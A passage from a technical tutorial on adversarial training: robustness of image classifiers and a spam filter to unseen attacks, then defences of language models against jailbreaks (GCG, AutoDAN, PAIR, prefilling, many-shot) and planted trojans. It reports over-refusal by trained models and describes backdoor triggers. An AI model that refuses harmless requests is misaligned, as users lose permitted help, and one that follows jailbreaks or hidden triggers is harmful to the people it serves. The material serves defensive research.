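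The results for one network, ResNet-50, show how uneven the transfer can be. The figures are percentages of images the network classified correctly. The kaleidoscope attack lays coloured shapes over the image.

| Training | Unaltered images | $L_\infty$ attack | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Average of the eight test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| On $L_\infty$ attacks | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
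| On $L_2$ attacks | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 13.9 |

Training on $L_2$ attacks raised accuracy against the JPEG attack, which was not used in training, from zero to almost 40%, but barely raised accuracy against the kaleidoscope attack. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at least 20 points.

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a much larger network, scored well without adversarial training. It got every image wrong under the standard $L_\infty$ pixel attack but averaged 19.2% on the eight test attacks, so a model's result against the standard attack can be a bad guide to its results against others. ConvNeXt-V2-large differs from ResNet-50 in both design and training data, and the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

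### A held-out design for spam messages

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a held-out design to test a spam filter for text messages. For the filter, they trained BERT, an older language model, on a collection of 67,010 messages after setting aside 10,000 for testing. They simulated a query-only attacker with nine ways of disguising spam.

For the held-out experiment, Salman and colleagues took 10% of the spam in the training data and disguised it in two ways, by inserting a random letter into a word and by inserting invisible characters. They added these messages to the training data and retrained BERT with the same settings. They used the other seven disguises only for testing. Five of these alter letters or words much as inserting a letter does, and Salman and colleagues put them in the same class. The other two change how a computer encodes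 or displays the text. One replaces letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, and the other uses hidden codes to reverse the order in which characters appear.

For comparison, they trained another copy of BERT on all nine disguises. The gap is the difference in accuracy between this copy and the one trained on two disguises, and it serves the same purpose as the division in UAR. The table gives the percentage of disguised spam that each version caught.

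| Held-out disguise | No adversarial training | Trained on two | Trained on all nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| Similar-looking symbol, such as 0 for o | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | −0.3 |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 |
| Reversed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
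| Letters from another alphabet | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 |

The gap was at most 2.3 points within the same class but 19.8 points for letters from another alphabet, where about one disguised message in five still got through. Salman and colleagues concluded that robustness transfers within a class but much less reliably to attacks that work differently.

The small gaps within the class are weaker evidence than they look, because BERT already caught 94% to 97% of those messages before any adversarial training, which left little room for improvement. Training on two disguises achieved half as much improvement against inserted spaces as training on all nine did, and about two thirds as much against letters from another alphabet. By this measure, transfer to the other class was no worse than transfer to inserted spaces, but the filter started out so much worse against the other class that a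 large weakness remained.

The result also depends on how the researcher groups the attacks. Salman and colleagues initially list invisible characters and letters from another alphabet together as "imperceptible". A developer who grouped attacks by what a reader can see would have put these two in one family and concluded that robustness transfers poorly within it.

Salman and colleagues also tested whether each disguise would survive being sent to a phone, by sending ten messages of each imperceptible type to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and letters from another alphabet arrived intact, but the codes that reverse the display order did not. The researchers therefore excluded reversed text from their threat model, so only one realistic attack provides evidence on transfer between classes.

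The paper says in one place that the full version was trained on messages from the test set, and in another that they came from the training set. If they came from the test set, the full version had an unfair advantage and the gaps are too large. Its accuracy may also be too high because it faced disguised messages that Salman and colleagues had generated earlier, rather than a new search against the retrained filter.

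### Bounding the gap between two threat models

Montasser and colleagues' guarantees, discussed above, apply when the learner can call the attacker's own program during training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied a learner who cannot do this. The learner trains against a source threat model $S$, and the real attacker uses a target threat model $T$. Here a threat model means only the set of allowed changes. $T$ contains every change in $S$ and some others. If the attacker uses only changes in $S$, Dai and colleagues call the attack foreseen, because the worst-case loss on $S$ already covers it.

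Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the model's average worst-case losses under the two threat models, and $\hat{L}_S$ the loss that the developer measures on its training data. The difference between what the developer measures and what it will suffer has two parts:

$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat{L}_S)$$

The part $L_S - \hat{L}_S$ comes from new examples, and $L_T - L_S$ comes from new kinds or sizes of change. A test that runs the training attack on new data measures only $L_S - \hat{L}_S$.

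To bound $L_T - L_S$, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into an answer. They define the variation of $h$ under a threat model $N$ as

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\Big]$$

This is the furthest apart that two allowed versions of the same input can be in the model's features, averaged over inputs. If small changes in the features cause only small changes in the loss, then

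$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how fast the output of $g$ can change as the features change, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The worst input in $T$ and the worst input in $S$ are both allowed under $T$, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition of $V(h, T)$. Multiplying that maximum by $\sigma$ and $\rho$ gives a limit on the difference in their losses.

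The developer can't compute $V(h, T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an expansion function $s$ that increases with its input, equals zero at zero and satisfies $V(h, T) \le s(V(h, S))$ for every feature extractor the model could use. If such a function exists, reducing the variation on the training attacks also reduces the bound on the variation for the unseen ones.

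For example, the linear fraud detector from earlier has weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and its score can serve as the only feature. If the fraudster can change each input by up to 0.1, the score can move by 0.35 in either direction, so the variation is 0.7. If the real limit is 0.2, the variation is 1.4. Doubling the limit doubles the variation for any choice of weights, so $s(v) = 2v$ is an expansion function.

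With the logistic loss, both constants are 1 and the bound on the extra loss is 1.4. For the fraudulent payment that scores 0.3, the worst loss rises by about 0.19, from 0.718 to 0.913. The bound holds, but it is about seven times the actual increase. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and may not predict the loss under unseen attacks well.

Now suppose that the company trains only against changes to the first input, while the fraudster can also change the second. A detector that gives the first input a weight of zero has no variation on the training attacks, but its score can still move a lot when the second input changes. No expansion function exists in this case, because $s(0)$ must be zero, so reducing variation on the training attacks guarantees nothing about the fraudster's attack. A new family of changes can cause this problem.

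Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method by adding a penalty, called a regulariser, to the usual min-max problem:

$$\min_{f = g \circ h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'') \rVert_2\Big]$$

The first maximum is ordinary adversarial training on the $n$ training examples. For the second, the inner step also searches for the two allowed versions of each input whose features differ most, and the outer step makes those features more similar. The developer sets the weight of this second term, $\lambda$. Most of the experiments used the whole network as the feature extractor.

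They tested networks against larger $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes, small spatial distortions and changes of colour, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all of these and the training attack. A network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, got 2.5% of images right. Adding the penalty raised this to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%. For a network trained on $L_2$ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against all the attacks from 0.3% to 11.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from spatial distortions, where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4%.

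The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. For networks trained on $L_\infty$ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against all the attacks from 2.4% to 3.5%. The penalty helped against attacks that Dai and colleagues had not used in training, but the networks still misclassified most images when the attacker could choose among the attacks.

It is unclear whether deep networks have an expansion function. Dai and colleagues proved that one exists for linear feature extractors under some conditions, when the attacks limit changes by a norm such as $L_\infty$ or $L_2$. For deep networks, they measured variation in 315 saved models for each kind of training attack and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. These measurements covered only $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes, so they provide little evidence about a family such as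 coloured shapes.

### Reporting the results

Averaging the attack success rate (ASR) over several attacks can hide one that works. The best-of-all ASR is the share of test cases that at least one attack in the set breaks. Suppose three attacks each break 10 out of 100 test cases. The average ASR is 10% whichever cases they break, but the best-of-all ASR ranges from 10% if they all break the same cases to 30% if none of their cases overlap. An attacker who can try all three succeeds at the best-of-all rate.

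In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-10 network trained on $L_2$ attacks without the penalty averaged about 27% accuracy over the four unseen attacks, but it classified only 0.33% of images correctly under every one of the four. The average also depends on the mix of attacks. The spam filter trained on two disguises missed an average of 4.8% of messages over the seven held-out disguises, largely because five were easy for it. It missed 20.3% of messages disguised with letters from another alphabet, so its best-of-all ASR was at least that high.

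Adding an attack can only raise the best-of-all ASR or leave it unchanged, so it makes sense to compare two models only on the same set of attacks. Some attacks add nothing, as when the colour attack broke no image that the training attack had not already broken, for every network that Dai and colleagues trained on $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. Reporting each attack's ASR as well lets readers see which attacks produced most of the successes.

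The report should also state what the attacker could see and the attacker's budget, including the computing time and the number of queries, search steps and restarts for each test case. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their attacks became more effective with longer searches. A model that resists an attack for ten steps may fail after a hundred. If a figure takes the best result from eight attacks, its budget is the combined budget of all eight.

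A detector that declines every payment has an ASR of zero, so the report also needs a figure for ordinary inputs. For a classifier, this is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and for a language model it is how often the model refuses harmless requests, known as over-refusal. The test data should also resemble ordinary use. The spam filter that Salman and colleagues trained on all nine disguises caught 98.66% of spam and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. At those rates, fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is legitimate when half of all messages are spam, but about one in seven is legitimate when only 5% are spam.

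Every ASR also has a sampling error. If an attack fails in all 100 independent test cases, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row nearly 5% of the time. When every attempt fails, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a success. Ten versions of the same ten payments aren't 100 independent cases, since a detector that catches one version will probably catch the others.

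Salman and colleagues report a test set of 300 attack messages. The largest gap within a class, 2.3 points, is therefore about seven messages, and two equally robust filters could differ by nearly that much by chance. The 19.8-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

More test cases make the ASR estimate for each attack more precise, but they provide no information about families outside the test. Even if families were independent random draws from everything attackers might try, a model that resisted all eight in a test could still be vulnerable to about 31% of the rest, at the same level of confidence. Researchers choose families they can think of and program, so the true figure could be higher.

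## Training against a simulated attacker with full access

A developer has its model's weights, so it can always simulate an attacker who has them too. After setting aside its held-out attacks, it needs a gradient-based search that takes little enough compute to run on every training batch.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues trained their image classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure for each training image is:

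1. Start from a random altered version of the image, within the limit on each pixel.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved past its limit, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the final altered image, using its correct label.

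In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each part of the gradient, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest allowed input.

The linear fraud detector shows how the number of steps affects what the search finds. Its weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the fraudulent payment scores 0.3, and the fraudster can change each input by up to 0.1. Suppose the search happens to start with changes of 0.05, −0.02 and 0.08, and moves each input by 0.04 per step. After three steps the score is 0.04, so the detector still flags the payment. After four it is −0.04 and the payment gets through, a failure that a developer who stopped at three steps would have missed. After five, all three changes are at their limits, and the search has found the combination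 that lowers the score most.

Each attack step needs a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. An ordinary training update needs one of each, so training with $k$ attack steps takes roughly $k+1$ times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps for handwritten digits and 7 for the small photographs of CIFAR10. They didn't restart the search from several points, because each image got a new random start whenever it came up again in training.

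A longer search in testing found failures that a shorter one missed. The CIFAR10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly against a single large step, 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. When the limit was large, networks trained on a single step learned to recognise the narrow set of images that the step produced, and had no robustness against PGD.

The limit on the size of the change, often called the radius, determines which attacks the model learns to resist. The digit network was trained with a radius of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly beyond that. A much larger radius would make the task impossible, since an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. Robustness also required a larger network and somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Small digit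 networks that could learn from unaltered images gave the same answer to every image when Mądry and colleagues trained them on PGD. The large CIFAR10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly after training on PGD, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

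### From pixels to words

PGD can't change text directly, because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

One way to search for attack prompts is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then runs the model on each candidate. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues built this search into a training method called R2D2. Each update to an attack used five rounds of GCG with 512 candidates per round, which took 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

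*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoids the discrete search. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that every later layer works with. The simulated attacker keeps the words the same and adds a small change $\delta_i$, limited in length, to each token's embedding. PGD works here much as it does on pixels. The changed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so nobody could type them.

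Their search took ten steps, with ten forward and ten backward passes, about 128 times fewer passes than R2D2 needs for one attack. Over a whole training run, one of their methods used about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2 and the other about 700 times fewer, partly because they used fewer and smaller batches.

### The loss of continuous adversarial training

An image attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, but an attack on a chatbot usually aims for a particular harmful reply. Each training example therefore has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$. The inner step looks for the change $\delta$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the outer step then solves

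$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward the refusal}} + \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away from the harmful reply}}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{ordinary behaviour}}\Big]$$

where $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The last term uses ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ without any attack. In practice the developer also gives each term a weight.

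The "away" term can dominate training. Suppose that under attack the model refuses with probability 0.8 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.01. Raising the probability of refusal to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.2. Cutting the probability of the harmful reply to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 4.6, even though it hardly changes what users see. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with a dominant "away" term stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a threshold for each of the first two terms, beyond which further improvement barely lowers the loss, and trained on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

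Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it compares the model with its original version. Let $h$ be the logarithm of how many times more strongly the trained model, under attack, favours the refusal over the harmful reply than the original model did without an attack. CAPO minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2, so the odds of refusing should be about 7.4 times the original odds. Going past the target raises the loss again, which helps keep the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

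Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with word-changing attacks that they had not used in training. GCG adds a suffix to the request, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the replies. The first three columns of figures give the attack success rate (ASR), and all figures are percentages.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
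|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |

Robustness to embedding attacks carried over well to suffix attacks, but less reliably to PAIR. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate against Phi-3-mini and changed it only slightly against Mistral. The attack success rates of zero for CAPO were measured on 40 harmful requests, so the true rates could be as high as 7%. Another attack, which began the prompt with 64 examples of a model complying, still succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO in 17.5% of cases.

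The improvement came from the embedding attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini and another model, Gemma, with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 for Phi-3-mini. Training with one large attack step worked about as well as training with ten, and cut GCG's success rate against Gemma by 62.5 points. But they tested the one-step version only against GCG, and one-step training on images had failed against a stronger search for attacks.

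### Attacking the model's activations

The embeddings are only the first set of numbers inside a language model. Each layer passes on its own set, called activations, and latent adversarial training changes these instead of the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into the layers $f$ before the attack and the layers $g$ after it:

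$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

They wanted to fix failures that nobody had found yet, not to prepare for an attacker who can reach the activations. They hypothesised that these failures are easier to trigger by changing the activations than by writing prompts. A huge number of prompts can express the same harmful idea, but later layers represent ideas more compactly, so one change to the activations might stand in for many prompts.

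For each task, the researchers first planted trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They then continued training on data without the triggers, and compared latent attacks with attacks on the input or embeddings and with random changes to the activations.

The vision results were the strongest. Casper and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 classifier on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection, leaving out the two most like the training attacks. They measured the area under the curve of best available trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than training on input attacks did, both for the unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a visible patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of an image, the advantage was only 1.5%.

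On text classification, where the model had to spot descriptions of people being injured, training against latent attacks was about 1% better than training against embedding attacks, both at resisting adversarial examples that people had written and at removing trojans. On text generation the results were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget harmful text and eight trojans, using two datasets. Training against latent attacks removed the trojans better than training against embedding attacks with one dataset, but worse with the other, although the trojans were the same. The researchers measured how likely the model was to produce the unwanted text, and didn't try any jailbreaks.

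Most of the vision models trained on pixel attacks became less robust to the 18 unseen attacks. In text generation, all three kinds of training sometimes strengthened a trojan, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Hubinger and colleagues saw the same effect in 2024 with a language model that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated a certain year.

Casper and colleagues tried attacking several layers and chose one that gave high accuracy and robustness. If they used the same attacks to choose the layer and to run the final test, the comparison favours latent training.

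Their attacker tried to cause any error, whereas the attacker in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) aimed for a specific harmful reply, as in CAT. This second attacker changed activations only at the prompt's positions, at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit for each layer. For Llama-3-8B, the table compares refusal training alone with refusal training that included both embedding and latent attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, and Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with GCG.

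| Attack | ASR, original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training without attacks raised PAIR's success rate, while adding the attacks lowered it but also lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by about 2.6 points. Llama-3-8B had no version with embedding attacks alone, so it's unclear from these figures how much the latent attacks contributed. The success rates may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automatic grader counted as successes were not.

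The combined training took nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap between R2D2 and the combined training was smaller in computing time, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many GPU hours.

Aiming for a specific reply also helped with trojans. Sheshadri and colleagues studied five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. They didn't use the trigger in training, but they knew roughly what the hidden behaviour looked like and directed the latent attacks at harmful text from another source. One model's replies to triggered prompts scored −7.0 on a measure of safety. Ordinary training on pairs of better and worse replies raised this to −1.3, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.8, not far from the 3.9 it scored without the trigger. Casper and colleagues' attacks had no such target, which may be why their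 results on trojans were less consistent.

### Why an attack that nobody can type helps in training

Someone with a leaked copy of a model can change its embeddings or even retrain it, while someone using a chat service can only send text. A model that resists every allowed change is safe from any attacker who stays within those changes. That argument doesn't cover text attacks here, because a suffix adds tokens instead of altering the existing ones, and a limit of about 5% of an embedding's usual size is probably too small to turn one word into another.

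One explanation is that every prompt acts through the model's internal numbers. If training makes the later layers produce a refusal whenever those numbers are close to the ones a harmful request produces, the model may also refuse a disguised version of the request. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training removes the internal machinery behind the harmful behaviour, but say their results support this idea without confirming it. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG. This suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit related weaknesses, but doesn't explain why.

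*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation using a much simpler model. The model's prompt contains $N$ examples of a linear rule, each with an input and an answer, followed by a new input. The model has to work out the rule from the examples without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. It multiplies each input by an embedding matrix $W$ and combines the results in a single attention layer.

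In training, the attacker changes the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, the attacker can't touch the embeddings and changes the last $M$ inputs by up to $\rho$ each, much as a suffix changes the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the average error $R$ under the test attack satisfies

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

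The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $W$ stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Suppose $W$ has two singular values, 2 and 1. The sum divided by the denominator is 17/1 = 17 without a training attack and 17/2 = 8.5 with $\epsilon = 1$. So training on larger changes to the embeddings lowers the bound on the error from changes to the inputs.

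The proof uses a simplified model with linear attention, unlike real language models. It also assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, the parameters start from a special pattern, and the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to solve. The model predicts a number, so nothing in the proof corresponds directly to refusing a request.

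The bound is also limited as an explanation. It contains the embedding matrix after training, which may itself change with $\epsilon$. If the matrix stays the same, a larger $\epsilon$ shrinks all of the model's predictions towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is impossible to attack but useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything. The bound allows such a model because of the constant at its end.

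The same formula suggests a way to improve training. If both singular values were 1.5 instead of 2 and 1, the fraction without an attack would fall from 17 to 2. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the CAT loss that makes the singular values more equal:

$$\beta \sum_i \big(\sigma_i(W) - \bar{\sigma}(W)\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is their average. Fu and Wang named the new method ER-CAT and tested it on six language models. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older model.

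| Model | ASR of GCG, CAT | ASR of GCG, ER-CAT | Usefulness, CAT | Usefulness, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT. But the results for Vicuna and Mistral are weak evidence for the penalty, because ER-CAT also weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1, while CAT weighted it at 0.5. A lower weight alone would tend to make a model more useful and slightly easier to attack, which is what happened to Vicuna. Llama-2 and Qwen became more robust despite the lower weight, which is better evidence. Llama-3.1 lost 16 points of usefulness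 and gained one point of robustness against GCG, while another suffix attack, BEAST, succeeded about twice as often as before. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on the two models tested, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser rescaling the gradients.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT and CAPO average the loss over the training examples, so a few requests that still break the model can disappear among many that don't. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the same embedding attacks but give more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Their method, WARDEN, considers every reweighting of the examples within a distance $r$ of equal weights, and trains on the worst one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory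 of how far one probability distribution is from another. The worst case over all these reweightings has a simple form:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda r + (\lambda + \kappa)\,\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

Each example's weight is proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$, where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ under attack and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the example with loss 3 gets 71% of the weight when $\lambda+\kappa$ is 1, but only 29% when it is 10. In one version of WARDEN, the model learns $\lambda$ during training, while the other version uses a short calculation to find the best $\lambda$ for every batch.

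The table shows the second version. ASR is the average over direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model and base method | ASR before | ASR with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered before | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
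| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The largest gains came where the base method had left many failures. Zephyr improved, however, while refusing more than half of the harmless requests. The version that learns $\lambda$ had a similar problem on Llama-3, where the ASR fell to zero but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests.

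The smaller gains are hard to separate from chance. Zhang and colleagues tested on 40 harmful requests and compared WARDEN with versions of CAT that they had trained themselves. Their CAT version of Llama-3 had an ASR of 6.3%, while a publicly released CAT version had 1.3%, a larger difference than WARDEN's gain. The average ASR is also lower than that of the strongest attack, GCG, which still succeeded against Mistral with CAT and WARDEN in 17.5% of cases.

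Too much reweighting lowered robustness. On Mistral with CAPO, the attack success rate was lowest when $r$ was about 0.1 and rose at larger values. Zhang and colleagues also caution that giving more weight to hard examples of a known attack doesn't guarantee robustness to a very different one.

### Choosing the settings

The developer has to choose where to attack, how far the changes can go, how long to search, and how much ordinary behaviour to preserve. The values in the table are starting points from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

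| Choice | Values that researchers used | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The embeddings, an early layer (3 of 24 or 4 of 32), or four layers spread through the network | The best layer differs between models, and a poor choice can strengthen a trojan |
| Radius | 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding size, for three models with 7 billion parameters | Too small a radius leaves nearby attacks uncovered, and too large a one can make the task impossible |
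| Steps | 7 to 40 for images, 10 for embeddings | The model resists the short search but not a longer one |
| Retained data | Seven ordinary conversations per harmful request, or a penalty for drifting from the original model | The model refuses harmless requests |

The radius is the hardest parameter to set. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose it for activations, where the size of a change has no clear meaning. Its effect is uncertain even for embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues write in their main text that a larger radius makes models more robust and less useful, but the figures in their appendix show usefulness increasing as the radius grows. A developer would have to try several values, using attacks reserved for tuning.

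Sheshadri and colleagues generally preserved ordinary behaviour better by penalising changes to the model's predictions than by mixing in ordinary conversations. Without either safeguard, training could become unstable.

Standard tests can miss over-refusal because many leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in normal use. A model may refuse only when the template is present. With the template, the R2D2 version of Zephyr refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and the CAT version refused 217, while the original model refused none.

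The phrasing of the training data can also mislead a developer. Most of the harmful requests in training were commands, and some models learned to refuse commands in general. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely, and it also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. A useful test therefore includes harmless commands and polite versions of the harmful requests.

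Another check is to let the attacker change the embeddings without limit. This attacker should be able to force any reply, so if the attack still fails, the likely cause is gradient masking, not robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this test, and the attack broke every model.

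## Training against simulated attackers that can only query

Training on gradient attacks can produce a model that seems to resist an attacker who has its weights but fails against one who doesn't. Kurakin and colleagues trained one such model, the image classifier Inception v3, on ImageNet photographs in 2017. To save computation, they altered the training images with a single gradient step instead of a longer search. The model then resisted single-step attacks but not longer ones. Because the longer attacks rarely transferred between models, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the model would also resist an attacker without its weights.

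Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that this was wrong. They built a single-step attack on one network and used it against another, changing each pixel by up to a sixteenth of its range. The table shows the percentage of altered images each version of Inception v3 misclassified. Both misclassified 22% of unaltered images.

| Training of the target | Attack built on the target itself | Attack built on another network, Inception v4 |
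|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| On single-step attacks | 26.6 | 36.3 |

An attack is normally strongest when the attacker builds it on the target, and this was true for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to an attack built on a surrogate. The gap was wider on handwritten digits, where Tramèr and colleagues measured the trained network's error at 3.6% under an attack built on that network and 18.2% under one built on a network with a different design.

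An attacker who has the weights can also use a surrogate, so the network's error under full access was at least 36.3%. The 26.6% figure came from a weak attack.

### Gradient masking

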